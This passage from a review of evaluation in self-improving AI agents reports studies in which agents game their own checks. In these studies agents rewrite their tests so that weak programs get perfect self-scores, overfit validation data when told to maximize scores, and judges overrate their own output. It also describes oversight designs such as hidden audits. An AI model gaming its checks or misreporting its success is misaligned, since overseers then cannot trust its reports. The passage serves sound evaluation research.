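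The guarantee also requires the test to be a random sample of held-out tasks. This condition fails if the language model saw the tasks in training, if the agent can open the test logs, or if an engineer reads the scores and gives the agent a hint.

### An experiment with 200 rounds

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a loop that improves a machine-learning program. The program uses map data from the public Covertype dataset to predict whether a patch of forest belongs to one particular cover type. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. The loop reused a test of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples, and the researchers measured true gains on 50,000 others that no method could access. They ran each promotion method 30 times at each test size, and counted a promotion as false if its gain on those 50,000 examples was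 zero or less.

| Method | True gain, 2,000-example test | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | True gain, 10,000-example test | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of eight | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 points | 71 |
| In the style of SICA | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 6.56 | 62 |
| In the style of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 4.03 | 18 |
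| Separate test at the 0.05 level | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Bonferroni correction | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

The rows named after SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine are for methods that imitate how those systems choose what to modify, so the results provide little evidence about the original coding agents.

With the smaller test, 75 of the 390 promotions made by the unguarded rule that promotes the highest score were false, yet the rule reached the same true gain as REUSE. The false promotions did little damage, since the worst lost 0.89 points and the loop kept finding real gains that outweighed such losses. The search may also have plateaued naturally, because no run of any method except REUSE gained more than 7.44 points.

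In this experiment, the guard helped more with measuring improvement than with increasing it. From the reused test alone, REUSE could certify an average gain over the starting program of at least 3.1 points with 2,000 examples and 5.3 points with 10,000. These certified gains are conservative, and none of the 60 exceeded the gain on held-out data. On the smaller test, REUSE also made about a quarter as many promotions as the unguarded loop, which leaves a person fewer changes to review. The unguarded loop's test score overstated its final gain by only 0.43 points on average, but the loop had no other measurement to show that the error was so small.

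REUSE had an advantage in this comparison because it screened candidates on 20,000 development examples before testing them. In a follow-up with new runs, it queried the smaller test only about four times per run. A variant that tested a candidate every round also made no false promotions, but with a 2,000-example test it averaged only one promotion per run. Much of REUSE's progress therefore came from having development data ten times the size of the test, and many coding agents have far less development data than that.

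Sun and colleagues also checked whether the final test prevented false promotions. They cut the development data to 500 examples, loosened the screening, and ran ten loops with the 10,000-example test. REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that did not truly improve the program and made 47 promotions, none of them false. When the loop promoted every submitted candidate without the test, it made six false promotions across five of the ten runs.

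### Betting on each candidate

REUSE fixes the size of its test in advance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a promotion rule that can end the test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The loop begins each comparison with an imaginary stake of 1. Whenever the candidate and the incumbent get different results on a task, the loop bets half its stake on the candidate, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the stake reaches 20, the loop promotes the candidate.

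If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is at best fair, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. This limit holds even if the loop checks after every task, whereas repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value would raise the error rate. A candidate that wins its first eight disagreements passes at that point, with a stake of 25.6.

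The size of the bet determines which improvements can pass. With bets of one half, the stake tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 45 and loses 30 ends with a stake of 0.08, even though it solves 15 more tasks. Smaller bets can detect smaller advantages but take longer.

ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen2.5 models that edit their own system prompts, mainly for school mathematics problems. The development test had only 40 problems, and a separate audit had 120. When no large improvement was available, a loop that adopted every prompt with a higher score made 13 to 21 promotions per run, and 72% to 100% of them were false according to the audit. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

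The unguarded loop did real damage here, unlike in the Covertype experiment, probably in large part because this test was smaller. At a 50% success rate, the standard error is 7.9 points with 40 problems and 1.1 points with 2,000, so noise on the smaller test can easily hide a harmful edit.

ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt, so that removing it would be a large, known improvement. PACE accepted that change and no others. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised accuracy by 74 points (standard deviation 4 across runs), while the unguarded loop raised it by 54 points (standard deviation 30). An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did as well as PACE on this obvious improvement. PACE's main advantage was stopping early, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations than the unguarded loop. The evidence is thin, with three to five runs per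 setting and one family of models.

PACE limits the error for each candidate, so its total number of false promotions can still grow as the run gets longer. Its proof requires every bet to be fair when the candidate is useless, and reusing the tasks can break that condition. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reuse to be tested by experiment. The separate 0.05-level test in Sun and colleagues' table is a simplified stand-in for PACE that leaves out the betting, so its seven false promotions do not directly measure how PACE performs.

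### Paying for fresh evidence

Wu and colleagues limit errors across the whole run by collecting new evidence for every decision. Their statistical Gödel machine lets the improver search freely on development data. Before a promotion, it freezes the candidate, sets aside an error allowance, and only then draws new examples to compare the candidate with the incumbent. Attempt k can receive an allowance of α/(k(k + 1)), so the total never exceeds α, however many attempts are made. Failed attempts use up their allowances too.

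For the tenth attempt with α = 0.05, the allowance is 0.00045. REUSE's allowance in round 10 after two promotions is about 430 times smaller because it uses the old tasks again. Fresh evidence can require many more evaluations. In a simulation with a numerical integration program, promotion after a quick check of eight examples led to at least one false promotion in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical Gödel machine made no false promotions and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed 8.9 times as many evaluations.

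A simpler rule, which confirmed each candidate separately at the 0.05 level, also made no false promotions in that simulation and used fewer resources. On a version of the task with a stricter accuracy requirement, even the quick look made no errors. In further synthetic runs, the statistical Gödel machine had a lower rate of false promotions than the simpler rule, but nearly all of those it avoided were changes with no effect. It also rejected more useful changes and ended with lower performance. A strict limit on false promotions makes most sense when a bad change would do serious harm or be hard to undo.

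A small image-classification run shows why confirmation is useful. From three training branches, the loop selected one that beat its parent by 0.43 points on development data. On 25,000 new draws from a separate pool of images, the branch won 401 of its disagreements with the parent and lost 405, so the loop kept the parent. In the previous round, a development gain of 11.7 points had become 11.9 on confirmation. The winner's curse would lead us to expect a small gain to vanish on new data more often than a large one.

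### Why reuse often does less harm than theory allows

Researchers were already worried that tests become less reliable with reuse before there were self-improving agents. In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions. It updates a contestant's public score only when a new entry clearly beats their previous best, and it rounds the scores it releases. In the same year, Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, which draws on differential privacy, a way of adding noise to answers so that they reveal little about any one example. Both methods let people query a test many times by limiting how much they can learn from each answer.

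Yet ordinary benchmarks have stayed more reliable than the theory suggests, even without such protection. In 2019, Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on a new version of the ImageNet benchmark, and Roelofs and colleagues analyzed competitions on the website Kaggle. Improvements on the old tests largely carried over to new data, despite years of reuse. The theory describes the worst case, in which someone exploits all the information in the test results. Most researchers instead try changes that they have independent reasons to think will work.

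In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) test this kind of explanation with AI research agents. They suggest that successful strategies are usually short and familiar, such as a known type of model with a standard training method and a few settings. A short description has little room for facts about particular test examples. If a newcomer can repeat the success from such a description alone, the success probably does not depend on peculiarities of the test.

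In one set of experiments, a Claude agent improved a machine-learning model while consulting a validation set. Another Claude model compressed the resulting strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent then had to reproduce the result from that prompt and the training data, without the first agent's code or the validation set. Across eight datasets, agents given 32-token prompts largely reproduced the original performance. In one language-modeling example, compressing about 30 design choices to 16 tokens did not reduce performance, but compressing them to eight reduced it sharply.

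Bertran and colleagues also restricted what the first agent could learn. After each attempt, it received one bit instead of a score, indicating whether the new model had beaten the best so far. Agents given this feedback did at least as well as those that saw full scores, which suggests that a self-improvement loop may lose little by hiding its scores, as REUSE requires. The limited feedback lets the researchers count the possible histories, much as Sun and colleagues do. With 5,000 examples and at most 50 attempts, their 95% margin of error is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh improvement.

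Overfitting did appear when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. These advantages disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a compressed prompt. An agent could check its own improvements the same way, by describing a rewrite in a sentence or two and asking a fresh copy of itself to implement it without access to the test. If the gain disappears, it may have come from details that matter only on that test, though a real but complicated improvement could also fail this check.

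The reassuring results come from validation sets with thousands of examples, whereas agent benchmarks often have fewer than a hundred tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used one of these smaller benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. Three models improved their scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, and the researchers used another 10 to choose the best scaffold and the remaining 34 as an audit.

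The average success rate on the audit was 63.2% both before and after the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that the loop overfitted to its training tasks. That is plausible, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a modest real gain. Even when they used all 89 tasks both to improve the scaffolds and to score them, the average success rate of a single attempt rose by only 2.1 points. They also suggest that a better scaffold may not help much on Terminal-Bench, because a simple shell tool is enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve.

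The gains were much larger on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, where the agent revised its scaffold separately for each game while playing it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 under the same limit on actions. The agent improved on the same games that supplied its feedback, but the aim was to do well at those games. Fitting the test is an error when the score is meant to measure performance on other tasks. An agent that will play one game a thousand times can reasonably tune itself to that game, and it needs held-out games only to estimate how well it will do on others.

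## Can an agent rely on tests and judges of its own?

The tests discussed so far existed before the run began, and the agent could not change them. Much real work comes with no such tests, so an agent may write its own or ask a model to grade the results. It then controls both the program and its evaluation. If a coding agent misreads a date format, it may put the same mistake into a function and its test, and the test will pass.

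Chen and colleagues found that 34 of the 90 studies they examined let a model's judgment guide development, and in 20 of those the agent judged its own work. In 14 of the 90, the system changed its own evaluator, grading criteria or tests. Eight of those 14 studies report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

### Ten rounds of rewriting a program and its tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such self-assigned scores can drift from real performance. Language models wrote programs to play Atari games. Each run started with a weak program and a set of tests. In each of ten rounds, the model read the program, the tests and the test results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of tests passed.

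The researchers measured real performance separately by having the final program play 30 complete games under conditions the model had never seen. For example, the game might repeat the program's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The model never received the results.

Seven models each tried five games. GPT-5.5 gave itself a perfect score in all five:

| Game | Random play | Human reference | GPT-5.5's program | GPT-5.5's self-score | Programs worse than random, out of seven |
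|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1.00 | 2 |

All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the 35 programs played worse than random. Six of those 15 were Pong programs. They lost every point, but random play loses nearly every point too, so the comparison makes them look worse than they are. Others failed more clearly, such as GPT-5.5's Seaquest program, which never scored.

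A self-score of 1.00 means only that the program passed its own tests, which may set a low standard. Part of the gap may also come from the hidden conditions, since an agent cannot test for a change in the game that it has no information about. But a self-improvement loop needs a score that ranks its versions, and it cannot rank them if every version gets a self-score near 1.00.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two ways these runs fail. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a good program, but its tests already pass, so it has no sign that anything is missing. The Pong runs mostly look like this. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a good program but loses it in later edits, while its tests change to fit the new version. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed back to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its self-score stayed near 1.00.

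An agent that optimizes against a check can learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Even an agent that honestly tries to pass more tests can drift toward situations that its program already handles.

Stricter rules for the self-written tests did not solve the problem. One rule let the agent only strengthen its tests, and another required each candidate to beat a trivial baseline. On Breakout, each rule gave a lower average score than no protection for four of the six models. An agent can satisfy the first rule by adding demanding tests for situations that rarely occur in the game, and it can satisfy the second while playing worse than its previous version.

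### How much the agent's evidence can reveal

There is a mathematical limit on any rule that accepts or rejects candidates using only the evidence the agent can see. Let α be the probability that the rule rejects a good candidate, meaning one that is no worse than the incumbent. Let β be the probability that it accepts a bad one. Guo and colleagues show that

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV is the total variation distance between what the agent sees in the good case and what it sees in the bad case. It is the most that the probability of any observable event can differ between the two cases. The limit holds because a rule accepts good candidates with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β, and these two probabilities cannot differ by more than TV.

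Suppose the agent sees only whether all its tests pass, which happens for 95% of good candidates and 90% of bad ones. TV is then 0.05, so the two error rates must add up to at least 0.95. If the agent accepts only the candidates that pass, it rejects 5% of the good ones and accepts 90% of the bad ones. A coin flip, with both error rates at 50%, is almost as useful. If only 20% of bad candidates passed, TV would be 0.75, and the same rule would have error rates of 5% and 20%.

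The inequality shows that self-written tests are uninformative when good and bad candidates produce nearly the same results, but finding out whether that happens takes experiments. The same condition applies to outside evidence, so an outside test that good and bad candidates pass equally often is just as useless. The inequality also describes the best possible use of the evidence, and an agent may do worse, for instance by overlooking a flaw that is visible in its own code.

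### A hidden audit that answers only yes or no

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL (Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop). The agent keeps its own tests for debugging, but a fixed procedure outside its control decides what the loop accepts. This procedure runs the candidate program and the previous one on hidden games and compares their average scores. If the candidate is clearly worse, the loop restores the previous program and its tests. The agent learns only whether the loop accepted the candidate.

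SEAL accepts candidates with small losses, so an accepted candidate is not necessarily an improvement. If the tolerance were 5%, for example, ten accepted candidates in a row could each perform 5% worse than the one before, for a total loss of about 40%.

These are the real Breakout scores after ten rounds, averaged over three runs. The number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores of the three runs.

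| Model | No protection | Rollback on self-written tests | Hidden audit | Audit with its scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
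| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 ± 2.2 | ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with the hidden audit than with no protection. If the audit made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 64, assuming the models are independent. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because three runs is a small sample and the results varied widely. Doubao's best and worst runs with the audit were 52 points apart.

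Revealing the audit's scores after a rejection lowered the average for five models and raised it for none. That fits the earlier argument for hiding scores, although most of the differences are small compared with the ranges.

Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement needs at least one acceptance signal outside the agent's control. Their results for rollback on self-written tests, the most direct check on this claim, seem to support it. In this method, the loop also restores the old version after a rejection, but the agent's own tests decide what to reject. Averaged over the five models that finished, it scored 9.6, compared with 9.8 for no protection and 21.6 for the hidden audit.

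However, the main experiment did not give every method the same number of candidates to try. A smaller pilot with four of the models did, and its results differed. The average Breakout score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with rollback on self-written tests and 15.4 with the hidden audit, so rollback on the agent's own tests achieved about four fifths of the audit's gain. For DeepSeek, it did slightly better than the audit, at 16.4 against 16.2. GPT-5.5 scored 19.9 with rollback on its own tests in the pilot but 7.2 in the main experiment.

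The pilot's results are reported without the number of runs or any ranges, so they cannot settle the question either. They suggest that much of the benefit comes from keeping the old version and going back to it. All three methods reached similar peaks, but unprotected runs then lost an average of 6.9 points, while runs with rollback based on self-written tests lost 0.5 and audited runs lost 0.4. Self-written tests can evidently catch some regressions, which weakens the claim that an agent always needs outside evidence.

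On three other games, agents with the audit did better than agents with no protection in nine of 12 comparisons, tied in two and did worse in one. DeepSeek's Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 204 to 1,092. None of these comparisons included rollback based on self-written tests, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the audit itself.

A hidden audit can also be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run, one accepted candidate raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 while the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The loop then rejected the next 19 candidates and stayed at 13.8. SEAL also uses the same audit every round and, unlike REUSE, keeps no error budget for doing so.

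### When a model is the judge

SEAL works for Atari because a program can count the points. Research reports and medical answers have no such score, so many loops use a model to judge their quality, often the same model that did the work.

Current models rank their own answers higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practicing physicians to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without being told which model had written which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight models favored their own answers, even those whose answers the panel ranked among the weakest.

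A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so it is important to compare how different models rank the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels of model judges, notes that naive comparisons can mix bias with quality. But Ansari and colleagues' design still measures how much a model disagrees with other models, not whether it is wrong. A model that favors a certain treatment will recommend it in its own answers and rank answers that recommend it higher, and that treatment may be the best one.

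*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a given test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to mark it as satisfied if the answer was their own than if it came from an unrelated model.

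GPT-5 showed the most extreme bias when judging code, and was 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in other models' programs. It was also the most accurate judge of code in the study, with 97% of its verdicts correct, and the ratio can be very large when a judge makes few mistakes about other models' code. The bias probably arises because a model that misses a special case when writing a program misses it again when checking the program. Two of the 12 judges were no more lenient with their own code. Majority votes among judges from five model families reduced the bias on a test of instruction-following but did not remove it.

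A judge's constant preference does limited harm in a self-improvement loop. If the judge overrates both the incumbent and the candidate by ten points, the difference between their scores is still correct. Overlooked failures do more damage, because a judge that cannot detect a bug in the incumbent will give no credit to a rewrite that fixes it. A bias that grows during the run produces false gains.

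### When the audit shares the judge's bias

Chen and colleagues work out how a growing bias affects an audit. Let u be an agent's true quality and b the amount by which the development judge systematically overrates it. Apart from random error, the development score is u + b. Suppose that the audit's grader shares a fraction λ of this bias, so that the audit score is u + λb. Subtracting the starting agent's score from the final agent's gives, on average,

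audited gain = true gain + λ × (growth in b)

Suppose a loop truly improves an agent by 1 point, but the agent also learns to write longer and more confident reports, which raises the judge's bias by 6 points. The development score rises by 7. An audit that shares half of the bias shows a gain of 4 points, and one that shares none of it shows the true gain of 1. If the development judge also grades the audit, the shared fraction λ is 1 and the audit shows a gain of 7 points.

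The bias grows because the loop builds on each candidate that the judge picks for the wrong reason. If every promotion adds at least δ to the bias and no step reduces it, the audit overstates the true gain by at least λδ times the expected number of promotions. For example, with λ = 0.6 and ten promotions that each add half a point of bias, the audit overstates the gain by at least 3 points.

Chen and colleagues describe a self-play experiment by Zhou in which the share of a model's answers that a judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that matched a hidden answer key stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three judges also accepted many of the wrong answers. Using a judge from another model family therefore does not guarantee a small λ.

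*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that the reliability of an agent's own checks depends on how independent the checker is from the agent. It lists graders that inherited an agent's mistakes because they were trained on data from the agent's runs, and training methods that collapsed when they rewarded a model's own confidence.

To estimate λ, an agent needs at least some grades whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest getting these from executable checks, expert panels whose members agree, or a fixed set of labeled examples. The grades should cover work from late in the run, because a judge that was accurate about the starting agent may be much less accurate about an agent selected for its high scores from that judge.

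### Improving without a test

The strongest argument for self-judgment is that nothing better is available for some tasks. Tests may not exist, experts may be too slow or expensive, and the work may eventually exceed what experts can assess.

One alternative is to change the task so that part of it has an exact answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) describes training models for open-ended tasks, such as creative writing, through a game in which the environment secretly makes one participant the spy. A program can check every guess about the spy's identity, so this reward needs no judge. But the reward measures success at finding spies, so separate evidence is still needed on whether the training improves a model's writing.

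In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the open-ended tasks and used one open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the agent, the judge and the improver. Their method, MASS, gives the model small research projects, such as testing a trading strategy on past data. For each project, the model writes a workflow that divides the work among copies of itself. It then runs the workflow, compares the result with its best so far, and revises the workflow using its own criticism.

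The model then runs its best workflow 18 times on each task, ranks the results, and trains on the transcripts of the top 15. The trained model fills all three roles in the next cycle. A model that only criticizes its own answer may repeat the error that produced it. Dividing the work among the roles is meant to provide a perspective that a single copy lacks.

Lee and colleagues assessed the outcome with two judges from outside the loop, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On three tasks kept out of training, the model won 53.9% of comparisons with its original version after one cycle and 69.9% after two, excluding ties. Its agreement with the outside judges also rose from 73% to 91% and then 93%, although its training contained only examples of doing tasks, not of judging them.

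This is encouraging, but the evidence has weak points. There were only three held-out tasks, and although each outside judge graded every pair three times, repeated grading makes the verdicts steadier without adding tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 generated the tasks it helped to grade. Agreement between judges is also evidence of accuracy only if they do not share the same mistakes.

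Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 on MLR-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and from about 29% to 32% on ScienceAgentBench. Scores stayed roughly flat on the two coding benchmarks with executable tests, and the change on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 37.3% to 35.2%, was within the variation between runs. MASS trained on research projects, so it may have improved at research even though its coding scores stayed flat. But the tests least likely to share a model judge's bias do not support the 69.9% win rate.

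Lee and colleagues argue that judging was not the main bottleneck. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than using it as both judge and improver. With the original Qwen model in every role, the search eventually found workflows for 11 of 12 tasks that beat the model working without one in all six outside verdicts. A task counted if this happened in at least one of 20 rounds, so the total does not reflect later declines, and sharp regressions sometimes followed good rounds.

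### What happens when the judge changes

MASS replaces its judge after each cycle, so the loop's scores from different cycles are not comparable. Suppose one judge gives version A a score of 60, and its replacement gives version B a score of 70. If the new judge would have given A a 75, B is worse by the new standard despite its higher score. The loop has to grade both versions with the same judge to compare them. Lee and colleagues did this in their final assessment by using outside judges for every version.

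An agent can outgrow a judge that never changes. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite the code and prompts of a paper writer while a fixed model reviewer graded the papers. They trained neither the writer's model nor the reviewer. The reviewer ended up accepting all 75 papers in the validation set, so its decisions could no longer show which writer was better.

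The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the judge along with the agent. It divides the search into periods and freezes the judge within each one, so that scores from the same period are comparable. During each period, it tests possible replacements on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as real papers labeled as accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the system replaces the judge only if a candidate scores higher on those examples. If it does, the system erases every score that depended on the old judge and regrades old work as needed.

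This design lets an agent check its judge even when it has no test for its own work. Journals and conferences have already judged many papers, and mathematicians have graded many proofs, so the agent can compare its judge's verdicts with theirs.

The comparison between judges allows for small samples by using a cautious estimate of each judge's accuracy, the 5th percentile of its probability distribution given the results so far. A judge that is right on five examples out of five gets an estimate of 0.61, while one that is right on 45 out of 50 gets about 0.80. If every measured accuracy is within η of the true accuracy, the judge with the highest measured accuracy is at most 2η less accurate than the best judge. Because the same examples are reused, judges can overfit to them, and the examples may not resemble what the agent writes later.

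The baseline system's reviewer had this last problem. It accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at about the same rate, but it was less accurate on labeled papers (80%, compared with 88% for the baseline reviewer). Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two kinds of paper are equally good, and nobody checked whether they were.

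How strong the results are depends on who did the grading:

| Task | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Comparison system | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (DeepSWE) | 82.1% of tasks | 75.0% | The benchmark's hidden tests |
| Writing research papers | 40.5% accepted | 21.8% | Four model reviewers, one from the system itself |
| Writing Olympiad proofs | 4.33 out of 7 | 4.07 | Three model graders, one from the system itself |

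The coding result has the most trustworthy grader, and its comparison system was a similar search without an evolving code reviewer. But the test had only 28 tasks. The scores correspond to 23 and 21 tasks solved, and a difference of two could easily be luck. On the Polyglot programming exercises, the lead was 119 tasks to 116.

The paper-writing result is larger and does not depend on the system's own reviewer. The other three reviewers accepted an average of 43.7% of the best writer's papers and 25.7% of the baseline's. Finding the best writer took about five times as much search as finding the baseline, but another version found with nearly the same amount of search as the baseline averaged 42.0%. However, all four reviewers are GPT-5.5 with different instructions, and GPT-5.5 also wrote the papers. No human reviewer read them. The agents clearly became better at satisfying GPT-5.5 as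 a reviewer, but the experiment cannot show how much better their papers became.

The proof-writing result depends heavily on the system's own grader, which gave the evolved agent an average of about 4.9 out of 7 and a proof-writing procedure designed by hand about 4. The other two graders gave the evolved agent 4.03 and the hand-designed procedure 4.08. A judge whose bias grew along with the agent would produce this pattern, but with only 20 problems it could also be chance. The other two graders still scored the evolved agent above the one from a search with a fixed judge, which got 3.60. Both of these graders also run on GPT-5.5, so a firmer answer would require people to grade the proofs.

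## What can an agent learn by reviewing its own work?

An agent can use the transcript of a run to work out whether the run succeeded and, if it did not, what went wrong. The transcript contains far more information than a score, which does not show why the run got that result. Judging success and diagnosing failure take different abilities, and most experiments test them separately.

### Did the run succeed?

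In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Reviewers running on the same model as the agent then estimated the probability that the attempt would succeed. The reviewers could read the code but not run it.

Some reviewers saw only the task and the original code. Others saw the attempt a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Two groups saw the finished patch, and one of them was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

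| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate before the task | After the task | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average in the table is too high. The estimates fell during the task, and Claude's dropped from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate. But they fell by similar amounts in runs that succeeded and runs that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting whether a run would succeed.

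An agent's estimates of its success can be poorly calibrated, or they can fail to separate successes from failures, which is called poor discrimination. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30 of 100 tasks. A reviewer that gives every task a 30% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates are useless for finding the failures. Another reviewer gives 95% to every success and 90% to every failure. Its average estimate of 91.5% is far too high, but its discrimination is perfect, so an agent that redoes everything rated below 93% will catch all 70 failures.

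*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) gives the usual formulas. AUROC, the measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first reviewer's AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second's is 1. Expected calibration error sorts the estimates into bins and averages the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each bin. This error is 0 for the first reviewer and about 0.6 for the second.

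An agent can use past results to correct poor calibration. If tasks it rated 90% likely to succeed have always failed, it can learn to treat that rating as a warning. But this correction can't separate successes from failures that received the same rating. An agent that wants to find its failures therefore needs discrimination (the ability to rate successes and failures differently) more than calibration.

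Reviewers who saw the finished patch were barely better than chance at telling successes from failures. Their AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Reviewers who had seen no patch did slightly better with all three models, at 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is significant by itself, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. For one task, a reviewer who had seen no patch estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. Another reviewer estimated 82% after seeing a neat-looking patch, which failed.

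Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration with every model. In one example, a standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the fix 25%. But for GPT, the instruction lowered estimates almost equally for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so a simple correction based on past results would have done at least as well. Estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones with Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), but these differences could be due to chance. Bug-hunting reviews also cost more than twice as much.

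An agent's estimates of its own success are a poor measure of improvement if they differ little between successful and failed runs. Suppose a reviewer rates successful runs five points higher than failed ones, on average. A rewrite that raises the success rate by 20 points then raises the average estimate by only one point. A rewrite that only makes failed patches look tidier could raise the average estimate by more.

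### What has changed since the first studies of self-correction

These results resemble earlier ones. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often made their answers worse when they tried. A survey by Kamoi and colleagues that year concluded that prompting a model for feedback on its own answers helped only on certain tasks.

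Agents now often get outside feedback as they work. A coding agent can run its program and read the error message, which the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not do. Models have also improved since the three in that study.

Newer models did much better at spotting failures in *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, October 2026), in which five models supervised agents doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor could let it go ahead or, once per run, replace it with another. It did not know how the run would end. The supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in only 1 to 8 of the 25 heading for success.

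One supervisor, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, intervened in all 62 failing runs and only three of the successful ones, even though 41 of the failures came from that same model. This is good evidence that a model can recognize trouble in work done by the same model. But Canale and Soulis dropped 40 of 143 candidate runs because their outcomes changed too often when the agent was restarted partway through, and these borderline runs are probably the hardest to judge.

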